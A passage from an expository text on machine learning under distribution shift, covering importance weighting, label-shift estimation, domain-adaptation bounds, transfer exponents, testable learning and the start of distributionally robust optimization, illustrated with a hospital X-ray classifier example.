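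The weight still depends on the labels under Q, which the developers don't have. Under covariate shift, the probability of a label given an input is the same in P and Q, so it cancels and leaves w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which depends only on the inputs. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed fitting models with these weights.

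The method requires the label probabilities for a given input to be the same under P and Q. It also requires that every input that can occur under Q can occur under P, because if an input never occurs under P, there are no examples of it to reweight.

In the two-hospital example, the weight is 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for an image from hospital A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for one from hospital B. The test sample of 1,000 images contained 18 errors at A and 30 at B. The weighted total is 18 × 5/9 + 30 × 5 = 160, or 16%, which is the error rate in deployment.

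This works because the developers treat the hospital as part of the input. If they left it out, the first premise could be false. For example, an image might be equally common at both hospitals but come from a patient with pneumonia more often at B. Its weight would be 1, so weighting would not correct for the higher chance of pneumonia in deployment.

If a fifth of the deployment images came from a third hospital and A and B shared the rest equally, the second premise would be false. The weighted errors from A and B would come to 12.8%. The true risk could be anything from 12.8% to 32.8%, depending on the classifier's error rate at the third hospital.

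### When weighting changes the fitted predictor

Developers can also train with the weights by choosing the predictor with the lowest weighted error. Shimodaira showed that, with enough data, these weights are best if no setting of the model's parameters matches the true relationship. If some setting does match it, ordinary unweighted fitting is best. For samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between these weights and equal ones, and he gave a criterion for choosing them.

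For example, suppose the true value at x is x², and x can only be 0, 1 or 2. In training these inputs make up 45%, 45% and 10% of cases, and in deployment 10%, 45% and 45%. The best-fitting straight line for the training data predicts 3.05 at x = 2, where the true value is 4, and its mean squared error in deployment is 0.49. With importance weights, the best-fitting line predicts 3.79 there, and the deployment error falls to 0.19. The weighted line is worse at x = 0, but that input is rare in deployment.

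A parabola can pass through all three points. The weights then make no difference to the fit, because there is no error to reduce at one input by increasing it at another.

### The cost of large weights

The 16% estimate is less reliable than the 4.8% estimate because only about 100 of the 1,000 test images come from hospital B, but they make up half of the weighted total. One more error at B raises the estimate by half a percentage point, while one more at A raises it by about 0.06 points.

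A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, which is n divided by the mean squared weight. Here the mean squared weight is 0.9 × (5/9)² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78, so 1,000 examples carry about as much information as 360 drawn directly from Q. This figure applies when the quantity being estimated is unrelated to the hospital. But this classifier makes most of its errors on the heavily weighted images, so for estimating its risk, the sample is only as informative as about 184 images from Q.

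The same quantity appears in the guarantees of Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. If M is the largest weight and E[w²] is the mean squared weight under P, then for a predictor fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk_Q(h) ≤ weighted error + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E[w²] ln(1/δ)/n)

For the two hospitals and 95% confidence, the added terms are 1.0 and 12.9 percentage points, so the developers can certify a risk of at most about 30%. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the largest weight, would add 19.4 points. For a finite hypothesis class, ln|H| is added to ln(1/δ) in both terms, as in the earlier proofs. Cortes and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, there is a fixed positive probability that the weighted error of some predictor in the class differs from its true risk by an amount that grows with E[w²]. Because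 of this lower bound, a better proof could not remove the dependence on the weights.

Sometimes the weights have no upper limit. Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves with the same width and centers only 0.05 standard deviations apart. The ratio between them grows without limit far out in one tail, but points that far out are very rare under both curves, and the mean squared weight is only 1.0025. Cortes and colleagues prove a bound for cases like this, where E[w²] is finite but M is not. The guaranteed margin shrinks more slowly, so halving it takes roughly six times as many examples instead of four.

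Other shifts are much harder to correct. Suppose both curves have the same center, but the deployment curve is ten times as wide. About 76% of deployment cases then lie more than three training standard deviations from the center, but only about three in a sample of 1,000 training examples do. Each of those three counts at least 86 times as much as an example at the center, so they largely determine which predictor the algorithm selects. For bell curves, E[w²] is finite only if the training curve is more than about 0.71 times as wide as the deployment curve. In an experiment with two-dimensional data, Cortes and colleagues found that learning succeeded when this ratio of widths was 0.75. At 0.3, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples.

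Practitioners often cap large weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it. If the X-ray developers capped their weights at 2, they would estimate a risk of 7% instead of 16%. In the experiments of Cortes and colleagues, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Sorting the examples by weight, dividing them into groups, and giving each example its group's average weight worked better.

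### Estimating the weights from unlabeled data

The calculations so far require known weights. Under covariate shift, the weights depend only on the inputs, so developers can estimate them from unlabeled deployment cases. They can estimate P(x) and Q(x) separately and divide, but estimating a distribution is hard when each input has many features. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* proposes estimating the ratio directly.

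One direct way to estimate the weights is to train a second classifier to distinguish deployment inputs from training inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns an input a probability d of coming from deployment, that input's weight is d/(1 − d). For example, with 1,000 training images and 1,000 deployment images, hospital B supplies 100 of the training images and 500 of the deployment images. An image from B then has a 5/6 chance of coming from deployment, so its weight is (5/6)/(1/6) = 5, as before.

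The weights have to reflect every difference between the training and deployment inputs, including differences irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose an X-ray has ten independent features unrelated to pneumonia, such as which corner the date is printed in, and each changes from a 50/50 split in training to 80/20 in deployment. One feature gives a mean squared weight of 1.36. Because the features are independent, these values multiply, so ten give 21.6, and 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 46. For this reason, *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) recommends reducing the number of features before weighting.

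*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) first trains a network to compress each input into a short summary that predicts the label, then estimates the weights from the summaries. This method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants compared on six datasets. But if the summary leaves out something relevant to the label, the label probabilities for a given summary can differ between P and Q even when the probabilities for a given input do not.

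### Estimating label frequencies under label shift

Under label shift, the probability of an input given its label cancels, leaving the weight Q(y)/P(y). Developers then need to know how common each label is in deployment, where they have no labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease. Some months later it flags 5% of patients. The classifier misses some patients who are ill and flags some who aren't, so the share it flags differs from the share who are ill, but developers can use its error rates on labeled training data to estimate the true share.

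Suppose a classifier flags every image with the shadow from the earlier example, so it flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. At the clinic it flags 13.5% of images. If label shift holds, its rates for ill and healthy patients are the same there as in training, so the share q of patients with pneumonia satisfies

0.135 = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.035/0.7 = 5%. Half the training patients had pneumonia, so the weights are 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for them and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for the others.

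With more than two labels, there is one such equation for each label the classifier can output. The rates at which it gives each output for each true label form its *confusion matrix*, and solving the equations means inverting this matrix. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, as long as the matrix is invertible. With two labels, this only requires the classifier to flag ill and healthy patients at different rates. The training data must also include every label that occurs in deployment.

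A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 clinic images, the margin of error on the 13.5% is about 2.1 points, and dividing by 0.7 gives a margin of about 3 points on the 5% estimate. If the classifier flagged 30% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, the divisor would be 0.1 and the margin about 25 points. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove also grows as the matrix gets closer to being non-invertible. Chance can also make the estimate negative, for example if the first classifier flagged only 8% of the clinic's images. Lipton and colleagues set the weight to zero in that case.

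An older method uses the probabilities a classifier assigns, not just its final answers. It starts from the label frequencies in training, averages the probabilities over the deployment cases to get new frequencies, adjusts every probability to fit these, and repeats the last two steps. For the clinic, the estimated share of patients with pneumonia falls from 50% to 27.7%, then to 17.0%, and eventually to 5%. According to *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025), a 2020 version that first corrects the classifier's probabilities does better than matrix inversion. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the classifier's probabilities must be reasonably accurate on the deployment data, a condition that later papers rarely mention. For the matrix approach, *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) derives narrower confidence regions for the weights than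 inversion gives.

### Weights in heavily trained networks

Lipton and colleagues used their estimated weights to retrain neural networks, which improved accuracy on images with simulated label shifts. In their CIFAR-10 tests, they trained for only ten epochs, or passes through the data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, studied what happens when training continues for longer.

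They trained networks to tell cats from dogs for 1,000 epochs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favor of cats to 256 to 1 in favor of dogs. The weights had a large effect on how many images the networks classified as dogs early in training, but this effect had mostly disappeared by the end. Networks with different weights gave the same label to 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting points. The effect also faded when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases, but this took over 100 epochs, and developers usually train BERT on such a task for only three or four.

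The parabola suggests that this happens because a large network can fit every training example, so it doesn't have to accept errors on some to avoid them on others. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved for linear classifiers that if some boundary separates the classes perfectly, the weights affect how fast training approaches its final boundary but not where that boundary lies. When the classes overlap, the weights also affect where the boundary lies.

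In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give a simple argument that reweighting doesn't change the final boundary in the separable case. Giving an example a weight of 5 is the same as including it five times. Training with the usual loss function ends at the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, and copies of an example don't move that boundary.

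"Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?" attributes the weak effect of weights in large networks to the loss function rather than the networks' size. The usual loss shrinks exponentially with z, the distance of an example onto the correct side of the boundary. Increasing z by ln 5, or about 1.6, therefore cancels a weight of 5, and that increase hardly matters once z is large. With a loss that shrinks like 1/z, z would have to be five times as large to cancel the same weight. In the paper's experiments, a loss that shrinks more slowly in this way gave test accuracy up to 9% higher than the usual loss with weights.

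Byrd and Lipton found that stopping training early or penalizing large parameters (L2 regularization) preserved some of the effect of importance weighting, but the size of the effect then depended on the stopping time or the penalty, and nobody knew how to choose these to match the weights. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't help. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions but threw data away. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found a strong early effect that faded.

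None of this affects the use of weights in testing. The identity holds for any fixed predictor, however it was trained, so if the premises are true, the weighted error on a held-out sample is still a fair estimate of risk under Q.

### Two answers from the same images

The fall in shadows from 45% of training images to 13.5% of the clinic's fits covariate shift as well as label shift, so developers without labels from the clinic must choose a premise. Under covariate shift, the weights are 0.135/0.45 = 0.3 for images with a shadow and 0.865/0.55 = 1.57 for the rest. The two premises lead to different conclusions about the same patients and the same classifier:

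| Premise | Patients with pneumonia | Chance of pneumonia given a shadow | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 27.7% | 89% | 17.2% |
| Label shift | 5% | 30% | 10.5% |

More images of the same kind would make each row more precise but would not help to choose between the rows. No amount of unlabeled data can confirm or refute that the label probabilities for a given input are unchanged, because those probabilities could take any value without altering the images.

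Unlabeled data can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, the clinic's classifier would flag 10% of images even if every patient were healthy, so a rate of 5% over a very large number of images would show that the assumption is false. Lipton and colleagues suggest a broader check, which compares the deployment inputs with the reweighted training inputs. Passing this check doesn't confirm label shift, since the 13.5% rate passes whether or not label shift holds.

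The choice between assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift therefore depends on what people know about causes. Lipton and colleagues favor label shift for diagnosis, since diseases cause symptoms, but they add that neither assumption holds if something unobserved affects both the inputs and the labels. A new scanner could also violate the label shift assumption.

Confirmed diagnoses for 20 of the clinic's patients with a shadow would usually be enough to tell which row of the table applies. About 18 of these patients would have pneumonia under covariate shift and about 6 under label shift. But those diagnoses are labels from Q, which reweighting was supposed to make unnecessary.

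## Bounding and testing the difference between training and deployment

Reweighting works only if developers know what kind of shift has occurred. Another approach allows any kind of shift, as long as P and Q are not too far apart. It bounds the risk under Q by the risk under P plus a measure of the distance between the two distributions. Shai Ben-David, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, did much of this work.

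### Total variation distance

The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Since "h errs" is an event,

risk_Q(h) ≤ risk_P(h) + TV(P, Q)

In the two-hospital example, the event whose probability changes most is "the image comes from hospital B", which rises from 10% to 50%. The distance is therefore 40 percentage points. The bound is 4.8% + 40% = 44.8%, while the true risk in deployment is 16%.

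The bound is so high because it has to hold for every classifier. A classifier that was right about every image from hospital A and wrong about every image from hospital B would have a risk of 10% under P and 50% under Q, which is the full 40-point rise that the bound allows. The actual classifier gets 70% of hospital B's images right, and its risk rises by only 11.2 points.

In *Lecture 2* of a Columbia course, Tian (2024) splits the distance between the training and deployment distributions into two terms. The first is the total variation distance between the input distributions, and the second is the average difference between the label probabilities for a given input. Under covariate shift, the second term is zero.

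The developers could calculate the distance here because they knew each hospital's share. Usually they would have to estimate it from samples, which is infeasible for inputs with many features. Suppose each input is a string of 100 bits. Under P, all 2¹⁰⁰ strings are equally probable. Under Q, only a randomly chosen half of them can occur, all equally probable. The distance is 50 points, but a sample from either distribution looks like a series of coin tosses. The only detectable difference is that repeated strings are twice as common under Q, and it would take about 2⁵⁰ draws, or 10¹⁵, to expect even one repeat. Every two additional bits double this number.

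The same example also rules out testing directly whether Q equals P, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the *dimension* of the inputs (their number of features).

### A distance based on disagreements

Both problems become smaller if the distance includes only the events that matter for the predictors in the hypothesis class H. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) introduced this idea, and *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gave the resulting bound its usual form.

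The bound uses two quantities. The first, D, compares how often two predictors disagree under P with how often they disagree under Q, and takes the largest difference over all pairs in H. (The 2010 paper works with twice this number and calls it the HΔH-divergence.) The second, λ, is the lowest total error that any single predictor in H achieves on both distributions:

λ = the minimum over H of risk_P(h) + risk_Q(h)

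Write h* for the predictor that achieves this minimum. For any other predictor h in H, the proof takes four steps.

1. Whenever h is wrong about a case, either h* is wrong about it too or the two disagree. So risk_Q(h) ≤ risk_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*), where Q(h ≠ h*) is their rate of disagreement under Q.
2. By the definition of D, Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ P(h ≠ h*) + D.
3. Whenever h and h* disagree, at least one of them is wrong. So P(h ≠ h*) ≤ risk_P(h) + risk_P(h*).
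4. Combining these gives risk_Q(h) ≤ risk_P(h) + D + risk_P(h*) + risk_Q(h*), which is

risk_Q(h) ≤ risk_P(h) + D + λ

No step assumes that Q equals P, or that the label probabilities for a given input stay the same.

Suppose two predictors in the X-ray developers' class disagree on a share a of hospital A's images and a share b of hospital B's. Their rate of disagreement is 0.9a + 0.1b under P and 0.5a + 0.5b under Q, so the two rates differ by 0.4 times the gap between a and b. If this gap is at most 20 points for every pair in the class, D is at most 8 points. Suppose also that the best joint predictor errs on 5% of images at A and 10% at B. Its risk is 5.5% under P and 7.5% under Q, so λ is 13%. The new bound is 4.8% + 8% + 13% = 25.8%, well above 16% but much lower than 44.8%.

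### Estimating D without labels

Developers can estimate D from unlabeled images, because checking whether two predictors disagree about an X-ray does not require the patient's diagnosis. They search for the pair whose rate of disagreement differs most between the training and deployment samples. Ben-David and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs, as in the estimation of importance weights, except that the classifier must decide by whether two predictors h and h′ disagree on the input. D is twice the best such classifier's margin over guessing, so if it is right 54% of the time on equal numbers of training and deployment inputs, D is 8 percentage points.

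If H has a finite VC dimension, the estimate is reliable for any distributions, but it needs large samples. The rectangles of height and weight have a VC dimension of 4. For them, at 95% confidence, the published formula adds 4.4 percentage points to the bound even with a million unlabeled cases from each distribution.

By contrast, λ contains risk_Q(h*), which nobody can calculate without labels from Q. Ben-David and colleagues use λ to formalize the judgment that two tasks are related. In their example of a spam filter that moves to a new user, λ is small if users mostly agree about what is spam. When λ is large, no predictor in the class does well on both distributions, so we can't expect minimizing the training error to produce a good predictor for deployment.

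### Two worlds with the same data

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a learner with labels only from P cannot, in general, drop any of these conditions or replace one with the assumption of covariate shift, whatever algorithm it uses.

The construction for λ can be restated with the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. In training, only odd numbers occur, all equally often and all labeled 0. In deployment, only even numbers occur, again equally often. The hypothesis class contains the threshold rules, which predict 1 below some number and 0 from there on. Two such rules disagree on an interval, and the counts of odd and even numbers in any interval differ by at most one, so D is only 0.2 percentage points.

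Suppose every even number has the label 0 in one possible world and the label 1 in another. Covariate shift holds in both because, within each world, every number has only one label. The learner receives the same labeled odd numbers and the same unlabeled even numbers in both worlds, so it must choose its predictor in the same way. Whatever it predicts for an even number is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its risks in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

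The worlds differ in λ. If the even numbers have the label 0, the rule that always predicts 0 is perfect and λ is zero. If they have the label 1, every threshold rule has a total error of at least 100%. The example still works if each even number has a tiny probability under P, because a training sample of ordinary size would still contain none.

A second theorem shows that a small λ and covariate shift are not enough if D is large. Deployment inputs might come entirely from a region that is rare in training. Errors there add little to a predictor's risk under P, so the training data give little evidence about which predictor is right in that region. Ben-David and colleagues use two simpler cases of this kind to compare reweighting with ignoring the deployment inputs. In the first, reweighting lowers the risk under Q from 100% to nearly zero. The second has the same training data and deployment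 inputs but the opposite deployment labels, and reweighting raises the risk from zero to nearly 100%.

The four-step proof shows that a small D and a small λ are together enough. Assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing, and that assumption can't replace either of the other two. Even under stronger assumptions, a learner may need impractical amounts of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when a small class contains a perfect predictor for deployment and the two distributions are very closely related. But in some settings most of these examples can be unlabeled ones from Q, which are usually much easier to get.

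### Making the inputs look alike

The bound suggests improving a predictor by training a network to turn inputs into summaries that have the same distribution in training and deployment, which reduces D, while keeping the training error low. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes a small example in which this method achieves its objective perfectly but the deployment error is arbitrarily bad.

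Suppose half the patients have pneumonia in both training and deployment, and a network reduces each X-ray to a single digit. In training it gives 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for the others, but in deployment, where the images come from a different scanner, the digits are reversed. Each digit is equally common in training and deployment, so D is zero. A classifier that reads 1 as pneumonia makes no errors in training but misclassifies every patient in deployment. Reducing D has raised λ to 100%, and the developers cannot detect this from their data.

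*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) points out the same danger in reweighting the training examples to reduce the distance. The weights can increase λ by any amount, and since nobody observes λ, the sum the developers minimize may fall while the risk rises.

### The transfer exponent

Even when λ is zero, the bound can be far too pessimistic. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example with threshold rules. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, deployment inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct threshold is 1/2. The interval from 0 to 1 contains half the training inputs and all the deployment inputs, so D is 50 points and the bound cannot fall below 50%. But a learner that places the threshold at 0.52 errs on only 1% of training cases and 2% of deployment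 cases. No threshold has a risk under Q more than twice its risk under P, so both risks approach zero as the training data grows.

Hanneke and Kpotufe therefore measure how quickly the risk under Q falls as the risk under P falls. They define a predictor's *excess risk* as its risk minus the lowest risk in the class. A number ρ is a *transfer exponent* from P to Q if, for some constant C and every predictor h in the class,

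(excess risk of h under Q)^ρ ≤ C × (excess risk of h under P)

In the example, ρ is 1 and C is 2. The exponent ρ is larger when training cases are scarce near the boundary between the labels. Suppose the correct threshold is 0 and a learner puts it at t, so it mislabels the inputs between 0 and t. If those inputs make up a share t of deployment cases but only t² of training cases, ρ is 2. A predictor that is wrong on 1% of training cases is then wrong on 10% of deployment cases. To be wrong on only 1% of deployment cases, it must be wrong on only 0.01% of training cases.

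*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) interprets the exponent ρ as an exchange rate, in which n examples from P are worth about n^(1/ρ) examples from Q. With ρ = 2, 10,000 training examples are worth about 100 from deployment. The exponent can also be below 1. If training cases cluster around the boundary, as they might in a well-designed laboratory study, ρ could be 1/2, and 100 training examples would be worth about 10,000 from deployment. As with the secret-key code, the best training data in this case do not match the deployment distribution.

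Unlike D, the exponent depends on the direction of transfer. In the example with ρ = 2, training on the evenly spread cases and deploying on the others would give an exponent of 1. Hanneke and Kpotufe prefer a measure with this property because transfer from one hospital to another can be easier than transfer in the opposite direction.

They also consider developers who have some labeled examples from Q. Ben-David and colleagues had proposed choosing the predictor with the lowest weighted average error on the two samples, with weights that depend on D and the sample sizes. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that, in the worst case, no method improves on using only the more informative sample by more than a constant factor. For example, when the labels have little noise, the VC dimension is 10 and ρ is 2, either 100,000 training examples or 1,000 deployment examples are enough for an excess risk of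 roughly 1%. Developers can get the benefit of the more informative sample without knowing ρ. They can take all the predictors with nearly the lowest error on the training sample and choose the one with the lowest error on the deployment sample.

This theory assumes that the best predictor under P is also a best predictor under Q, rather than assuming that λ is small. If it isn't, the difference is added to the final risk. Developers without labels from Q cannot check this assumption or the value of ρ.

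### Learning with a test for shift

A bound that contains D is useful only if D can be calculated, and every known method for calculating it takes exponential time even for *halfspaces*, rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) avoids the calculation by allowing the algorithm to reject the deployment inputs. The algorithm receives labeled training examples and unlabeled deployment inputs, then either rejects the deployment inputs or accepts them and outputs a predictor.

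If some rule in the class labels every case correctly under both P and Q, the algorithm must have two properties:

- *Soundness*: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts, its predictor has a risk of at most ε under Q.
- *Completeness*: if the inputs have the same distribution in training and deployment, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

An algorithm could easily be sound alone by always rejecting, or complete alone by always accepting. When no rule is perfect, soundness allows a risk of ε plus a constant multiple of λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that some such dependence on λ is unavoidable.

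To get both properties, the algorithm needs a test that detects only those differences between P and Q that could cause a predictor in the class to make errors. It can't test whether Q equals P, because that takes exponentially many samples.

### Matching moments

The most general of their algorithms compares *moments*, which are averages of products of features, such as the average of x₁, x₁² or x₁x₂x₃. The degree of a moment is the number of factors in the product. For a chosen degree k, the algorithm does the following.

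1. It calculates the moments of the deployment inputs up to degree 2k, and rejects if any of them is not close to the corresponding moment under P.
2. Otherwise it finds the polynomial p of degree k that best fits the training labels, coded as +1 and −1, by least squares.
3. It accepts, and predicts +1 where p is positive and −1 where p is negative.

This works if the correct rule f lies everywhere between a lower and an upper polynomial of degree k whose average squared difference under P is small. The fitted polynomial p is close to f under P because it fits the labels well. Under P, f is also close to the lower polynomial, so p is too.

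This closeness carries over to Q if the moments of P and Q match up to degree 2k. The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its average is a weighted sum of those moments and is nearly the same under P and Q. So under Q, p is also close to the lower polynomial, and the lower polynomial is close to the upper one. Since f lies between the lower and upper polynomials on every input, f is also close to p under Q. The predictor errs only where p differs from f by at least 1, so its error rate under Q is at most the average squared difference between p and f.

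For example, suppose each input has 100 features with values +1 or −1, all combinations are equally probable under P, and the label is whichever value is more common among the first three features. This rule equals the polynomial (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, so k can be 3 and no approximation is necessary. The algorithm has to check the average of every product of up to six different features. There are about 1.3 billion of these averages, all zero under P, and their number grows only as the sixth power of the number of features.

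The uniform distribution over a random half of all strings would pass this test, although its total variation distance from P is 0.5. Its low-degree moments are almost exactly zero, and a rule that depends on three features is about as accurate on that half of the strings as on all of them. But if features 50 and 51 always had the same value in deployment, the average of their product would be 1 and the algorithm would reject, even though the correct rule uses neither feature. So a rejection is not evidence that a predictor would have done badly.

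### Running times for halfspaces

The algorithm's running time depends on the degree k, which depends on how well polynomials can approximate the rules in the class. For halfspaces, Klivans and colleagues also found faster methods for some cases. In the table, d is the number of features.

| Halfspaces | Distribution of training inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary passes through the center of the data | Any "log-concave" distribution, such as a bell curve, with the same spread in every direction | Any | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
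| Any boundary | Bell curve in every direction | Some halfspace is perfect under both P and Q | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Any boundary | Bell curve in every direction | Any | d^Õ(1/ε²) |

With ε = 0.05, log(1/ε) is about 3 and 1/ε² is 400. Ignoring constants, the second method takes time proportional to d³ and the third to d⁴⁰⁰, so in practice nobody could run the third at this accuracy.

The faster methods use the fact that two boundaries through the center that meet at a small angle classify inputs differently only in the thin wedges between them. The algorithm can find the correct boundary approximately from the training data, and then check that few deployment inputs lie in such wedges. This fails when the boundary is so far from the center that nearly all the training examples have the same label, because they contain little information about the boundary's direction. In that case the algorithm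 uses moments of degree about log(1/ε) to check that the deployment inputs don't spread out much further than the training inputs. If they don't, nearly all of them lie on the same side of the boundary as nearly all the training examples, so the algorithm can safely give them all that side's label.

### Rules that are harder to learn with a test

For some classes, the test makes learning much slower. Klivans and colleagues prove this for convex sets when the inputs follow a bell curve, and for *monotone functions* when all inputs are equally probable. A monotone function is a rule where changing a feature from no to yes can never change the label from yes to no. Ordinary PAC learning of these classes takes time of about 2^√d, but any algorithm that is also sound and complete needs 2^Ω(d), where Ω(d) means at least some constant multiple of d.

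The difficulty can be seen in a set of 100,000 random strings of 100 yes/no features. With probability above 99%, no string in the set has a yes everywhere that another one does, so a monotone function can label the strings in any way. If deployment inputs come only from this set and their labels were chosen by tossing coins, a learner that sees 100 of these inputs will probably find no repeats. It then can't distinguish them from inputs drawn from P, so it must accept them to satisfy completeness. The training examples don't help it predict the labels, because almost none of them is related in this way to a string in the set. Its risk in deployment will therefore be about 50%, which violates soundness. The possible size of such sets grows exponentially with the number of features, and so does the amount of data the learner needs to detect them.

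### Extension to neural networks

The first results concerned classifiers with simple boundaries. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to networks that predict a number. Its algorithm approximates the network with a polynomial and compares the training and deployment inputs using the polynomial's features. The kernel method lets it do this without listing all the features. If the algorithm accepts, the root-mean-square error under Q is at most the lowest such error in the class under P, plus λ, plus ε, where λ is now the lowest sum of root-mean-square errors under P and Q that a single network in the class achieves.

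For networks with one hidden layer of smooth sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the size of the labels and 1/ε if the training inputs are bounded and meet a further technical condition. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that for bounded training inputs, their running times match the best known for learning without shift.

They assume nothing about the deployment inputs, but they need a limit on the size of the deployment labels and prove that some such limit is necessary. If one deployment case in a million had a label of 10,000 where the network predicts 0, that case alone would add 100 to the mean squared error, and no one could detect it from unlabeled samples.

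The guarantees also weaken quickly as networks grow. For general networks with t layers and k units in the first hidden layer, the running time contains a factor of 2^(k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε), ignoring constants and logarithms. Image classifiers often have more than ten layers, but even with ten layers, 100 units in the first hidden layer and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about five million.

### Rejecting single cases

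An algorithm that rejects a whole deployment sample is of little use to a hospital if only a few images are unusual. An older model, *PQ learning*, lets the learner reject individual inputs instead. The learner must reject at most a fraction ε of inputs from P, and the probability that it accepts and misclassifies an input from Q must also be at most ε.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two models are equally hard if the learner has to succeed for every training distribution. The proof gives an algorithm that turns a learner that rejects whole samples into one that rejects single inputs. When the original learner rejects, it has distinguished a deployment sample from a training sample, so it can be used to make a weak guess about which of the two a single input came from. By combining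 many such guesses, the algorithm divides the inputs into regions of three types. In some regions the original learner accepts, and the algorithm uses its predictor. Where nearly all inputs come from deployment, the algorithm rejects them. Where nearly all come from training, it can predict anything, because deployment inputs rarely occur there.

Computer scientists already had reasons to believe that PQ learning of halfspaces takes too long when the training distribution can be anything, since a fast method would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Because of the equivalence, the same now applies to learning with a test, so some assumption about P, such as the bell curves in the table, is necessary. Klivans and colleagues found an exception. If the learner can ask for the label of any input it likes before it sees the deployment inputs, it can learn halfspaces efficiently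 whatever P is.

### What acceptance certifies

When no predictor is perfect, the usual guarantee after acceptance is a risk of at most λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest risk in the class under P. This is weak even when P and Q are the same, because λ is then twice opt and the bound becomes 3 · opt + ε. If the best predictor errs on 4% of cases, the algorithm may err on 12% plus ε.

Stavropoulos removes the middle term by asking for something different from the predictor. For every rule f in the class, the predictor's rate of disagreement with f under Q must be no more than f's training error plus ε. The developers can check this without any labels from Q. Applying it to the best joint rule h* gives

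risk_Q(h) ≤ Q(h ≠ h*) + risk_Q(h*) ≤ risk_P(h*) + ε + risk_Q(h*) = λ + ε

He also proves that learning in this sense is at least as hard as ordinary learning without a perfect predictor. For halfspaces and bell-curve inputs, this gives a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) on the running time of algorithms that use the data only through averages, which form a broad family.

No such test can detect the remaining λ. Suppose that, as in the earlier example of concept shift, doctors lower the threshold for hypertension, this time from 140 to 130, and 15% of patients have readings between the two. A classifier that learned the old threshold perfectly now errs on those patients. The distribution of readings hasn't changed, so D is zero and a complete algorithm has to accept. Its guarantee still holds, because every threshold rule has a total error of at least 15% on the old and new diagnoses together, which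 makes λ 15%.

Acceptance therefore guarantees a low risk only if λ is small. The test replaces the part of the premise Q = P that concerns inputs with a condition developers can check. The other part, that one rule in the class works well both in training and in deployment, is still a claim about the world of the kind Jackson wrote down in E. In the hypertension case, the developers could learn that this claim was false by asking the hospital which threshold its doctors now use.

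## Training for a set of possible deployment distributions

Suppose the X-ray developers have no images from deployment and know only that the mixture of hospitals may change. They can't reweight their sample, because they don't know the new mixture, and they have no deployment inputs to test for a shift. But they can list the distributions that might occur and choose the predictor that does best under the worst of them. This is *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO). For a set U of distributions, it selects the predictor h for which

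the largest value of risk_Q(h), over all Q in U,

is lowest. If the deployment distribution is anywhere in U, the risk in deployment is at most this value. If U contains only P, DRO is the same as ordinary training, which looks for the lowest average error on the sample and which researchers call *empirical risk minimization* (ERM).

Suppose the developers have a second classifier, which errs on 8% of the images at each hospital. Let U contain every mixture of the two hospitals' image distributions. The worst mixture for a classifier then consists entirely of images from the hospital where its error rate is highest.

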